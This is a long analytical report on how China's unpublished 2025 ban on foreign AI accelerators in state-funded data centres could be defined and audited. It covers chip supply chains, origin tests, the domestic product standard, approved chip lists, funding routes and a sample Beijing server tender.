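# Enforcing a ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, and auditing compliance

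## What the ban requires and why checking it is difficult

In November 2025 the news agency Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new data centres receiving any state money to use only domestically made AI chips. These chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models. Data centres install them by the thousand and network the servers that hold them into clusters, which work as one system. The best-known accelerators come from the American company Nvidia, which makes the H200. The most prominent Chinese maker is Huawei, with its Ascend 910 series. Checking whether data centres follow the instruction is difficult, partly because Beijing has not published it and partly because an accelerator passes through many hands and several countries before it is installed.

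### The reported terms

The Reuters story, which The Jakarta Post ran as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), rests on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They described guidance for new data-centre projects that have received any state funds. In the weeks before the story, regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove all the foreign chips they had installed, or to cancel plans to buy them. Projects further along would get a decision case by case. (How anyone measures 30% is a problem in its own right.)

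The sources said the guidance covers Nvidia's H20, H200 and B200. The H20 was then the most advanced chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China. US law then barred sales of the more powerful H200 and B200 to China, but grey-market dealers supplied them anyway. The American companies AMD and Intel also sell data-centre chips in China.

The condition "any state funds" is very broad. Reuters had reviewed government tenders and estimated that Chinese AI data-centre projects had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. It noted that most data centres in the country had received some. The consultancy Trivium China reckoned in *How China's AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* that only a small group of private companies that build their own data centres would fall outside the ban. Reuters, however, said it was not clear how many projects the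 guidance covered.

One of the two sources also said that a state-funded project in a northwestern province was put on hold before construction began. The private technology company behind it had planned to fill the facility with Nvidia chips. This suggests that the guidance had some force, but we can learn little about auditing from it because there were no machines to inspect.

### What an unpublished rule means for an auditor

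Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Beijing had not published the directive. Reuters' sources did not say which agency issued it, and they said it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. Neither the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, nor the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, responded to Reuters. Searches up to early December 2026 found no official text or confirmation. A text may still exist, because an internal notice does not have to be published.

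The foreign ministry's silence on the day is weak evidence either way. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2025* (2025) does not mention the guidance, and the question from Reuters was about Taiwan. But those briefings usually start at 3 p.m., and The Jakarta Post published the story online at 4:25 p.m. Beijing time.

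An auditor also should not count the later coverage as confirmation, because most of it goes back to the same two people. The trade-policy database behind Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists the ban as in force, with an implementation date of 5 November 2025, which is the date of the news story. Regulators had been giving orders for weeks by then, so an auditor who used that date as the cut-off would treat an October purchase as made before the rule when it may not have been.

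An audit compares what a data centre contains with what a rule requires. Inspectors from the agency that issued the guidance presumably have its wording, but journalists and foreign researchers have only a news agency's summary. The summary doesn't make clear whether a cheap lease on public land or discounted electricity counts as state funding, whether "AI chip" includes the ordinary processors and network chips in the same server, or whether a chip is domestic if a Chinese company designed it and a Taiwanese factory made it. Two careful auditors could therefore agree on every machine in a data centre and still disagree about whether the owner had complied.

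Even with better definitions, someone without access to the permissions could not tell whether an Nvidia server in a state-funded data centre breaks the ban. There are at least three possible explanations for the server: the owner broke the rule, the owner had permission through the case-by-case decisions for projects past 30%, or the authorities quietly relaxed the rule. Trivium China observed that, without a public regulation, Beijing remains free to let some foreign chips in later if the ban proves premature.

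Other Chinese policies set different thresholds for the same chips, which adds to the difficulty. According to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*, news emerged in August 2025 of an instruction to data-centre operators to buy at least 50% of their chips from domestic makers. In June 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on a five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres. The planning agency was leading the work, state telecoms companies would run most of the sites, and local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. If the 80% refers to all the technology in a data centre, the plan is compatible with a total ban on foreign accelerators. If it refers to the accelerators themselves, up to one in five could be foreign, and the 2025 guidance no longer holds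 for some of the largest state projects. The wording permits both readings, and The Standard's *China prepares US295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* adds that discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

Guangdong, the southern province where Huawei has its headquarters, has published a policy milder than the ban. Its computing plan for the next five years, which the business news service Yicai covered in *广东：加强基础硬件供给能力，鼓励算力中心优先使用国产算力芯片* (2026), "encourages" computing centres to give preference to domestic chips. This could mean that the ban does not operate in Guangdong, but the plan could equally be aimed at private centres that the ban never covered. The plan is therefore not evidence either way about the unpublished ban. An auditor could cite the plan in public, but could not find a centre in breach of it, because it only encourages the use of domestic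 chips.

### How an accelerator reaches a rack

Suppose the auditor had the full text. The word "domestic" would still cause trouble, because no single place makes an accelerator. Take the H200.

Nvidia's engineers design the chip, largely in California. They produce a set of files describing billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the files to TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Each wafer yields a few dozen dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Meanwhile, a memory company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out very quickly. The main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American.

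A packaging plant, usually in Taiwan for the H200, mounts the die and the memory stacks side by side on a common base and seals them into one unit, which is what most people mean by "the chip". Its exterior has a brand and some markings, but they don't show where the memory came from.

Next, a contract manufacturer solders the packaged chip onto a circuit board and commonly mounts eight of these boards on a larger one. A server company adds ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies, cooling and a metal case. This can happen in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States or mainland China, and the finished server may carry the brand of a company that had no part in making its accelerators. A reseller then sells the server to the data centre or to a contractor building it. For licensed H200s in China, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA H200 sales to China reportedly approved, but shipments have not started*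 names Lenovo and Foxconn as local distributors. Finally, technicians bolt the server into a rack and connect it, and the owner records its model, serial number and location in an asset register.

A server with eight American-designed accelerators can therefore leave a Chinese factory under a Chinese brand, with an accurate "Made in China" label. Conversely, Huawei designs its Ascend chips in China, but they may contain memory from South Korea or a die from Taiwan. Chinese chip companies have a reason to look abroad for such parts, since US sanctions on chipmaking equipment have left SMIC and other leading domestic manufacturers short of advanced capacity. Beijing has treated memory as a separate concern before, when it banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023.

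Each step also hides some of the evidence from the step before. The package covers the die, the server case covers the board, and the reseller's invoice may list only a server model and a price.

### A buyer's ban and a seller's controls

The Chinese ban and American export controls both keep Nvidia chips out of Chinese data centres, but they restrict different people. Export controls bind the seller and anyone who ships or passes on the goods. Chips above certain performance levels cannot go to China without a licence from the US government. Washington began restricting Nvidia's advanced AI processors in 2022 and later extended the controls to the modified versions that Nvidia had developed for China, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). In January 2026 it began reviewing H200 licences customer by customer. China's 2025 guidance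 binds the buyer, and it applies to data centres that the state helped to pay for.

The US and Chinese rules also differ in geographic reach. US controls apply to Chinese companies abroad. Liu, in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026), noted that their overseas subsidiaries already could not buy advanced AI chips freely. The reported terms of the Chinese guidance do not extend to data centres abroad, such as those in Malaysia.

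One and the same model of chip can thus end up in four different legal positions.

| Route of an H200 | US export controls | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sale to a private firm, for a data centre with no state money | Complies | Complies |
| Licensed sale, then installation in a new state-funded data centre | Complies, if the licence allows that user | Breaches |
| Smuggled into a private data centre with no state money | Breaches | Complies |
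| Smuggled into a new state-funded data centre | Breaches | Breaches |

Real cases can be hard to place in the table. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) covers the first approved deliveries, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Those chips breach neither rule if they went into data centres built without public money. The H20 was the clearest example of a chip that could breach only the Chinese rule, since in November 2025 Nvidia could lawfully sell it to China but the guidance barred it from state-funded projects. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a possible breach of both rules. The centre is a national facility in Shandong province, so it clearly has public funding, but whether it broke the Chinese rule depends on whether the Nvidia products went into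 a new project and whether the guidance applies in Shandong at all.

China also restricts who can buy foreign AI chips, and an auditor has to keep this restriction separate from the ban. When the US cleared H200 sales in January 2026, TRT World reported that Chinese authorities still had the final say on whether the chips could enter the country. Officials planned to admit them for some commercial uses but bar them from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026). A private company with a city grant could be allowed to buy the chips under this restriction and still fall under the 2025 guidance.

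According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), by July companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why. These applications would be a useful record for an auditor who could obtain them. The published totals are much less useful because none is a count of chips in Chinese data centres. Digital Citizen gives a ceiling of 75,000 chips for each of about ten firms, or 750,000 in all, while The Straits Times gives a possible total below 200,000. James puts the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 per company, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

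Import approvals can conflict with the ban. Williams wrote in *Nvidia H200 China purchases face new Beijing limits* that approvals might go only to "special circumstances", and that reports repeatedly mentioned university research laboratories as a safe category. Most Chinese universities are public. If officials approve H200s for a public university's laboratory, either the laboratory is not a "data centre project" or the approval works as an exemption, and outsiders cannot tell which.

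Evidence of breaches of US export controls is therefore weak evidence of breaches of China's ban, and vice versa. A US smuggling conviction shows that chips were diverted illegally, but not that a state-funded data centre received them. Chinese tenders that name Nvidia processors, which Reuters was still finding in 2026, show demand, but the buyer may be private or the purchase may never have gone through. Inspection powers also differ, since Chinese inspectors can enter a data centre but US export officials need Beijing's consent.

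### What an auditor has to find out

Once the auditor has settled what "foreign" means and which data centres the rule covers, they still have to find out what each site bought, what is installed there, and where the installed equipment was made.

Checking purchasing records is the cheapest way to start an audit. Tenders, contracts, invoices and delivery notes can show that an owner ordered and paid for 2,000 Ascend accelerators, but not that those accelerators are the ones now running. The owner might have resold some, or a tenant might have brought in its own Nvidia servers, which would not appear in the owner's accounts.

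Finding out which chips are installed requires examining the machines, either by opening them or by querying them over the network. This reveals a tenant's Nvidia servers, and also shows when H200s mentioned in a tender never arrived. But an inspection covers only the halls the inspector gets to see, on the day of the visit.

To find out where the equipment was made, an auditor has to trace the supply chain back past the reseller and the server factory to the packaging plant, the memory supplier and the wafer manufacturer. The paperwork can be in order, and every machine can match the asset register, even when the dies in Chinese-branded chips come from Taiwan. The data centre's owner may not know this, because usually only the company that designed the chip has the full list of parts.

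## Defining "foreign" and deciding which data centres are covered

Without the text of the 2025 guidance, an auditor has to look elsewhere for a definition of "foreign". Other Chinese rules determine the origin of chips and servers, but each does so for its own purpose, and they can assign different origins to the same machine.

### Four tests of origin

The easiest test to apply is the nationality of the company that designed the chip. For most accelerators, an inspector could determine this in seconds from the model name and the company's registration. Reuters' sources probably had something like this test in mind, since they named only Nvidia models. The test is harder to apply to some chips, such as the first server processors from Hygon, a Chinese company. Hygon based them on a design licensed from AMD, so a strict reader could ask how much of a design has to be Chinese.

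Chinese customs practice instead bases a chip's origin on where its wafer was fabricated. On 11 April 2025, during a tariff war with Washington, the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association sent its members an urgent notice advising importers to declare the location of the wafer fabrication plant as a chip's origin, whether or not the chip is already packaged. SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025) reproduces the advice and the regulations behind it. Wency Chen's *Chip war* reports the same terms.

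The reasoning comes from general customs law. A product made in several countries originates where it was last substantially transformed, and the main sign of this is a change in the product's four-digit tariff code. Fabrication turns a blank wafer into integrated circuits, which have a different code. Packaging doesn't change the code, so a chip fabricated in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia is still Taiwanese.

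Under this test, an H200 isn't American. InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs* reported that American designers who outsource their manufacturing would therefore avoid China's retaliatory duties. Their chips would still be banned as foreign, because Taiwan lies outside the mainland's customs territory, whatever Beijing's position on the island's status. The test is harder on Chinese designers, since a Huawei chip with a die made by TSMC in Taiwan would also count as foreign.

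The evidence is also much harder to get. An auditor needs to know which factory made a particular batch, and a customs declaration may not show it. The association's advice concerns imports, and a chip that never crosses the border has no declaration. An accelerator that enters China inside a finished server may also have no origin entry of its own, because the importer declares the server.

A third test measures what share of the money spent on a product's parts went on parts made in China. It requires a costed parts list backed by contracts and purchase records. The supplier's nationality doesn't matter, so ordinary memory from SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi, near Shanghai, would count as domestic although the company is South Korean.

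The fourth test is an approved list. The inspector compares the model name with the names an official body has published and checks the date. All four tests give the same result for the H200 but different results for some of the Chinese chips meant to replace it.

| Test | Evidence the auditor needs | Nvidia H200 | Huawei Ascend 910 with a die from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's nationality | Model name, company registration | Foreign | Domestic |
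| Place of wafer fabrication | Factory records for the batch | Foreign | Foreign |
| Domestic share of cost | Costed parts list, contracts, purchase records | Foreign | Depends on the threshold and on how the list divides the parts |
| Approved list | Model name, date of listing | Not listed | Listed |

An auditor without the official wording can still keep a file on each model of chip, recording its designer, its known factories, its source of memory and whether it is on the list. Few files are needed, because a large cluster may contain thousands of accelerators but only two or three models. If Beijing later clarifies the definition, the auditor can reclassify the machines without visiting the site again. The factory entry is the least reliable, because a designer can use different factories for different batches of one model.

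### The domestic product standard

China has published one detailed legal definition of a Chinese product, which applies to purchases by government bodies. It is set out in the State Council General Office's Notice 34 (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The reporting on the 2025 guidance doesn't link the guidance to this definition, but an official who needed an existing definition of "domestic" might well use it.

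The maker must produce the product inside China's customs territory, and Chinese-made components must account for at least a set share of the product's total cost. For certain products, the maker must also produce key components or carry out key processes in China.

The first condition requires manufacturing, processing or assembly to turn materials or components into a new product with a new name and use. Packing, labelling, simple painting and polishing don't qualify. Factories in bonded zones, where imported parts can enter without duty, count as being in China, according to the finance and industry ministries' opinion on carrying out the notice (2025).

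The second condition depends on the distinction between first-level components, which go directly into the product, and second-level components, which go directly into first-level ones. In a server, an accelerator card would normally be first-level and the parts soldered to it second-level. The accountant generally assesses costs at the second level. A second-level component's cost counts as domestic, in full, only if the component comes from a factory in China. The domestic share is the cost of the domestic components divided by the total cost of the product.

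The finance ministry and the ministry for each industry have to set the required share for each product, along with any key components and processes. Until they do, a product only has to meet the first condition. Rödl & Partner's *China's new "domestic product standard" for procurement* (2025), a guide for foreign companies, describes the interim rule the same way and adds that a supplier need not hold the intellectual property.

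A server that a factory in Shenzhen assembles around eight Nvidia accelerators currently seems to qualify as Chinese-made, because the factory starts with boards, processors, fans and a case and ends with a machine that has a different name and use. China Briefing's *New Procurement Rules Favor "Made in China"* is stricter, warning that "mere assembly" in China is not enough. But the notice expressly includes assembly among the operations that can create a new product, and its rules for disputes let the makers of assembled goods prove Chinese production with their assembly records. The stricter reading makes more sense for token work. If a nearly complete server arrived from Taiwan and a technician in Shenzhen only slotted in the cards, an official could reasonably refuse to call that production.

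Suppliers don't seem to regard a foreign brand as an obstacle. In a declaration on Henan province's procurement site (2026), a supplier listed a Sony FX3 camera as a domestic product. The factory address it gave was a third-floor room in Beijing, so the declaration is poor evidence of where the camera was made, but it does show how one supplier understood the rule. Declarations for servers can omit the accelerators. 首信云技术有限公司 (2026), a supplier bidding in Beijing, declared two "GPU server" products as domestic, identifying each by server model and factory, and left the standard form's placeholder text where the cost share would go.

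That blank is legitimate for now, because the government has set no threshold for servers or AI chips. The first draft thresholds appeared on 30 October 2026. Xinhua's *政府采购中的本国产品如何认定，首批标准拟出台* (2026) lists the five products they cover: portable infrared gas analysers, reverse-osmosis water equipment, a type of electron microscope, fixed industrial robots, and small and medium helicopters. The draft for robots suggests what a server standard might look like. It lists 4 first-level and 19 second-level components, sets a minimum domestic share of 70%, and requires steps such as mounting parts on circuit boards to be done in factories in China.

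The two ministries picked products for which the industry could agree on a component list and domestic supply chains were reasonably complete. AI servers may fail the second requirement because Chinese high-bandwidth memory is in short supply, though the ministries haven't explained why they left servers out. The finance ministry has five years from January 2026 to set its thresholds, and each comes with a transition period of three to five years. A server threshold issued at the end of those five years, with the longest transition, would not become binding until about January 2036.

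### What the price preference does

Even a strict domestic product standard would not keep foreign chips out, because it mainly affects how bids are ranked. When domestic and non-domestic products compete for a government contract, the buyer deducts 20% from the price of the domestic bid before comparing bids. A domestic bid of 125 therefore ties with a foreign bid of 100. If the domestic supplier wins, the buyer still pays the full 125.

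A foreign product therefore wins on price whenever the domestic one costs over 25% more, and it can win at a smaller gap if the tender also gives marks for performance. A ban would exclude the foreign bid at any price. If an auditor found that a buyer had bought Nvidia servers through a properly run tender with the 20% deduction, that would show that the buyer followed the procurement rules, but not whether it also obeyed the 2025 guidance.

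Chinese procurement law does contain something closer to a ban. Huanqiu's *政府采购的"本国产品标准"来了* notes that the law already tells government buyers to purchase domestic goods, and in practice many tenders refuse imports. But Shanghai's finance bureau and its economy and informatisation commission (2026) define an imported product as one that came through Chinese customs and was produced outside the customs territory. Under that definition, a loose H200 board is an import but the Shenzhen server containing eight of them is not, so a supplier could offer the server in a tender closed to imports and also claim the deduction.

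Foreign chips can also benefit from the deduction as part of a mixed order. If domestic products make up at least 80% of the cost of everything in a bid, the deduction applies to the entire bid. Suppose a supplier offers 8 million yuan of domestic storage, network switches and ordinary servers, together with 2 million yuan of imported accelerators. The domestic share is exactly 80%, so the accelerators get the same 20% deduction as everything else. Shanghai's formula includes services in the total, so a bid with no foreign hardware can miss the threshold. For example, 7 million yuan of domestic goods with 3 million of installation and support gives a domestic share of only 70%.

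Notice 34 also conflicts with the easiest test of origin. It forbids government buyers to specify a brand or to exclude suppliers because of where a brand is registered or who owns it, and it bars regions and ministries from adopting policies that contradict this. A public university that wrote "no Nvidia" into its tender would be breaking a published rule to follow the unpublished 2025 guidance. Beijing could reconcile the two by treating the guidance as a condition attached to state money, or as a security measure. Without such an explanation, a buyer might reject the Nvidia bid on other grounds and not mention brands, which would leave the auditor with very little written evidence.

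### Working out a server's domestic share

A hypothetical server shows how the cost formula works. It costs 1,000,000 yuan to make, excluding labour. Eight accelerator cards from a Chinese brand cost 100,000 yuan each, or 800,000 in total, and the other parts, all made in China, cost 200,000. Each card contains 35,000 yuan of foreign memory, and the remaining 65,000 yuan is domestic.

The domestic parts of the cards come to 8 × 65,000 = 520,000 yuan. Adding the 200,000 yuan of other parts gives 720,000 yuan, or 72% of the server's cost, which would pass a threshold like the 70% in the draft for robots. If the eight cards cost the same but were entirely foreign, only the other parts would count, and the domestic share would be 20%. A cost threshold for servers would therefore exclude most Nvidia machines, unlike the present interim rule.

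The 72% share is sensitive to memory prices. If South Korean memory rose by 5,000 yuan per card, the server would cost 1,040,000 yuan and still contain 720,000 yuan of domestic parts. Its domestic share would drop to about 69%, and an identical machine would no longer count as domestic.

The result depends even more on how the component list divides the server. Notice 34 allows accountants to stop at the first level when that is good enough for the purpose. At that level the whole card is a single component made in China, and the server's share rises to 100%.

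The second level has a similar problem. In most AI accelerators the high-bandwidth memory is inside the chip's package, which puts it at the third level (after the card and the packaged chip), and the formula doesn't count third-level parts. A chip packaged in China can therefore count as wholly domestic even if its memory is foreign, and a foreign die in a Chinese-brand chip could go uncounted in the same way. If the packaging happens abroad, the whole packaged chip counts as foreign, even with a Chinese die. The 72% figure depends on the official list naming memory as a separate second-level component, and no such list exists yet.

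If Beijing uses a cost test against foreign accelerators, the list of components will matter at least as much as the percentage. It could also use the third condition to name the die and the memory as key components, so that a supplier couldn't offset foreign ones with cheap domestic fans and cases.

### The approved list

An approved list avoids this arithmetic. On 26 May 2026 two state bodies, one that evaluates IT security and one that protects state secrets, published the first results for AI chips in their "secure and reliable" assessment. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) reports that nine chips from seven makers passed and that the results are valid for three years.

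The list includes two chips from Huawei, the Ascend 310 and Ascend 910, and two from Alibaba's chip company T-Head, the Zhenwu M530 and M890. The other five are the Biren 166, Hygon's DCU-3G, Iluvatar CoreX's KCC-V100X, MetaX's MXC600 and Moore Threads' PH100. All nine passed at Level I, and DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* found no AI chip certified at a higher level.

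Cambricon, perhaps the best-known Chinese AI chip company after Huawei, isn't on the list, and neither is Enflame or Baidu's Kunlunxin. These absences matter if anyone wants to use the list as a test of origin. An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that companies choose whether to submit their products, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. A chip may therefore be missing because it failed or because its maker never applied. Cambricon had been on a separate state procurement list the previous December, and it was aiming to ship 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

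A state-funded data centre full of Cambricon accelerators would thus have no listed chips and, in the ordinary sense of the word, no foreign ones. An auditor who treated unlisted chips as foreign would report a breach that probably isn't one. A match is more useful, because it shows that the chip's designer is Chinese, but it doesn't show where the die or the memory came from.

The chip names are also ambiguous. Huawei has sold several versions of the Ascend 910, including the 910B and 910C, but both Li and DIGITIMES give the entry only as "Ascend 910". An auditor would need the test certificate or confirmation from the assessors to know which versions it covers. New chips will also be missing from the list until someone has submitted and tested them, and the first nine will need renewal in May 2029.

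The list binds only buyers that are required to use it under another rule. A precedent for desktop computers is 财政部、工业和信息化部's *关于印发《台式计算机政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）》的通知* (2024), a notice from the finance and industry ministries. It obliges party and government offices at township level and above, and the public institutions that support them, to require processors and operating systems that have passed the assessment. Other public buyers may leave the requirement out. A similar rule for AI chips could bind a city government's own computer room but not a public university. Tom's Hardware describes the AI chip list as a de facto catalogue for government agencies and central state-owned enterprises, but this does not amount to a legal duty for every data centre that receives state money.

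### A ban or a quota

Under a total ban, a single foreign accelerator in a covered data centre is a breach, and the auditor doesn't need to know how many other chips the site contains. To clear a site, though, the auditor has to be confident that it has no foreign accelerators anywhere, including in locked halls. Under a quota, a few overlooked chips seldom change the result unless the site is close to the limit, but the auditor has to estimate the size of the whole cluster and decide what to count.

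Whether a data centre meets a quota for domestic chips can depend on what is counted. Busan Metropolitan City in South Korea announced a data centre with 168 domestic accelerators and 32 Nvidia H200s, and gave the domestic share as 84%, which is correct by number of chips. But the H200s are there for training, the heavier work, while the domestic chips run finished models. Suppose, for illustration, that one H200 does as much computing as eight of the domestic chips. The 32 H200s would then equal 256 domestic chips, and the domestic share of the centre's computing power would be about 40%. A buyer facing a quota based on the number of chips could meet it with many small, cheap domestic chips and still do the heavier work on Nvidia's.

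China's draft plan of June 2026, with its 80% share for local technology, leaves this choice open. If the 80% applies to the cost of all the equipment, and accelerators make up 60% of that cost, a site could spend 20 of every 100 yuan on foreign accelerators, a third of its accelerator budget. The ban, if it still applied, would forbid all of that spending. It also matters whether officials measure the share at each site or across many sites. Constantin describes a single interconnected grid by 2028, run mostly by China Mobile and China Telecom. If officials measured the 80% across the whole grid, one site could use only Nvidia machines as long as enough other sites used none.

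One reason to prefer a quota is that domestic factories may not be able to supply everyone. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, and that the makers on the approved list compete for production slots at SMIC, whose factories ran at over 93% of capacity. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) warned that limited chip output could delay the 2028 timetable. Under a total ban, a shortage leads to empty racks or exemptions, and unpublished exemptions make an outside audit nearly impossible. With a published quota, everyone at least knows how much foreign equipment is allowed.

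South Korea abandoned a domestic-chip quota for its National AI Computing Center before anything was built. The government had wanted Korean chips to make up 50% of the center's AI semiconductors by 2030. Two calls for private partners, in May and June 2025, drew no bids, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*. In the third call, on 8 September, the government dropped the requirement and left bidders to propose their own ways of promoting Korean chips, as Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* reported.

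The quota alone doesn't explain the failed tenders. The ministry also cut the state's stake from 51% to below 30% and removed a clause that let public shareholders demand their money back from the private ones. Companies had complained about liability and doubtful profits, so the financial terms may well have mattered more than the quota. After the change, NVIDIA (2025) announced that over 50,000 of its chips would go to the centre and to three Korean cloud companies. Construction began in August 2026, with a target of 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028 and a zone for testing Korean designs (서, 2026, *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*). The Korean government retreated from the quota at the contract stage, before there was a cluster to inspect, so the case doesn't show whether auditors could have enforced one.

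### Which data centres count as state-funded

Suppose a Chinese city wants its university, hospitals and some local start-ups to have access to 1,000 Nvidia accelerators. If it gives a developer a cash grant to build a new data centre and buy the chips, the 2025 guidance clearly applies. But the city can get the same computing power in other ways, and whether the guidance covers those depends on what the authorities mean by "any state funds".

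The city could sell bonds and lend the proceeds to a company, which builds the centre and repays the loan out of its rental income. If state funding means only money the state never gets back, the company may buy Nvidia chips and the university may use them. Leaving out debt would also exempt some of the largest projects, since the June 2026 plan relies partly on sovereign debt. In South Korea, the government's own contribution to the national centre is 80 billion won by 2030, at most 4% of the more than 2 trillion won in equity and policy loans. A rule that counted only direct government money would treat that centre as almost entirely private.

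Cheap land and electricity are harder to trace because no money has to change hands. *Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for data centres in which towns and counties have won investments from some major cities. That competition gives local governments a strong reason to offer discounts. Suppose a county sells a plot worth 80 million yuan for 30 million and takes 0.1 yuan off each kilowatt-hour. A site drawing a steady 20 megawatts uses about 175 million kilowatt-hours a year, so the electricity discount is worth 17.5 million yuan a year. After five years the operator has received nearly 138 million yuan in help, none of it recorded as a grant. If the rule excludes such help, the county can replace its grants with discounts, and the public hospital can still rent time on the operator's Nvidia machines. Including it would bring almost every data centre in China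 under the rule, and auditors would have to value land sales and power contracts before they could start checking chips.

Some Chinese cities give companies and researchers computing vouchers that pay part of their bill at a data centre. Because the subsidy goes to the user, the data centre's accounts show only payments from customers. If vouchers don't count as state funding, a city can pay for its start-ups to train models on a private Nvidia cluster that never received a grant. But if they do count, a single student redeeming one would bring a cloud company with 10,000 customers under the ban. Applying the ban only above a minimum share of revenue from vouchers would avoid that, though someone would then have to audit the revenue.

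State-owned operators raise a different problem, because they may not need a subsidy. China Telecom can build a data centre with the money it earns from phone bills. As Huanqiu explains, Chinese law defines government procurement as purchases by state bodies, public institutions and public organisations using fiscal funds. The trial standard for green data-centre procurement, *绿色数据中心政府采购需求标准（试行）* (2023), has the same scope. State-owned companies aren't on that list, and they are often the suppliers. For example, 中国移动通信集团广西有限公司 (2026), China Mobile's company in the Guangxi region, signed a declaration as the supplier of storage and network equipment to a public buyer. If the 2025 guidance uses the procurement definition, a state telecoms company could equip its own data centres with foreign accelerators and sell the computing to ministries. Beijing's separate plan to keep H200s out of state-owned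 enterprises would close that gap only for those chips.

When servers are leased, the state may fund the building but not the machines in it. For example, a city might pay for the hall, cooling and power supply, while a private leasing company buys Nvidia servers and installs them there under a five-year contract. The project's own purchasing records would show no foreign chips, and its asset register might not list the servers. A rule that applied only to equipment bought with state money would let them stay. The reported guidance seems to cover whole projects, which should include these servers, provided that "the project" includes equipment brought in by tenants.

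South Korea has the reverse arrangement, in which the state pays for the chips and private companies pay for the data centres that house them. The government is spending about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 high-performance chips, which the OECD's entry on the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) places with Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. A Chinese rule that defined coverage by who owned the site would miss chips funded this way.

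Finally, the city can rent computing instead of buying servers. Its university signs a contract with a private cloud company for a set number of hours. Public research already works this way in South Korea. *삼성SDS, 국가 AI 연구용 GPU 컴퓨팅 서비스 개시* (최, 2026) reported that Samsung SDS, a private company, began supplying computing to universities and state research institutes under a government programme in July 2026. Notice 34 applies to goods involved in service contracts, but it's doubtful whether that includes machines that the provider owns and keeps. If it doesn't, a public body can run all its work on rented H200s without breaking any purchasing rule.

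The rented machines needn't be in China, either, because the reported guidance doesn't cover data centres abroad. The United States has moved to restrict this route for its own reasons. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports on the American rule of November 2026. The remaining limit on public users renting Nvidia chips abroad would therefore come mainly from the United States rather than from China's ban.

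No single definition of a state-funded data centre closes all these routes. The authorities would do better to attach one condition to the support and another to the customer. The first would apply the ban to any project whose grants, loans on easy terms, land and power discounts together passed a published value, and would cover every machine on the site, whoever owned it. The second would require any public body renting computing to specify domestic accelerators in the contract, wherever the provider kept them. Vouchers could carry the same condition, which would let a private cloud company keep using Nvidia chips for its other customers.

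The second condition is awkward to check because a cloud provider with both Ascend and Nvidia machines can move a customer's work from one to the other within minutes. The auditor would need the provider's records of which machines ran which job. A developer could also avoid the value threshold by dividing one data centre among several companies, each just below the limit, so an auditor would have to look at who controls them, as tax inspectors do.

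## Auditing the procurement records

After working out which sites the rule covers, an auditor can start with the paperwork from each purchase. In China, much of it is public when the buyer is a government body. In July 2026, the city agency that runs Beijing's government data systems published 北京市政务云算扩容项目智能算力购置部分 (Beijing Big Data Centre, 2026), a tender for AI servers. The 103-page file includes the bid forms and a draft contract, so it is a good example of the records an auditor would find.

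### One purchase, document by document

The first record is the funding approval, which a planning agency or finance bureau writes, usually before anyone has chosen the equipment. It establishes that the state put money in, how much and when, which can decide whether the 2025 guidance applies. It is weak evidence about the machines, because officials approve a budget and a purpose, and the buyer may change its plans afterwards. If an auditor can't get the approval, the tender may partly replace it. The Beijing tender, for example, states that the money is fiscal or inseparably mixed with fiscal money.

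The buyer or its purchasing agent writes the tender, which shows what the buyer wanted. The Beijing agency sought 16 servers of one type, 4 of another and a network switch, for at most 27.46 million yuan. It refused imported products. The tender named no accelerator, but it required at least 512 GB of high-bandwidth memory in each server of the first type. If each of these servers had eight accelerators, that would be 64 GB each, the capacity usually given for Huawei's Ascend 910B.

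Auditors can also misread such clues. For the second type, the agency offered extra points for compatibility with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. An auditor searching tenders for Nvidia's product names would flag this one, probably wrongly. Several Chinese designers build chips that can run CUDA software, and the same tender gave points for 1,536 GB of total memory, more than the 1,128 GB in a server with eight H200s. A tender is also only a request, and the buyer may cancel it or receive no acceptable bids.

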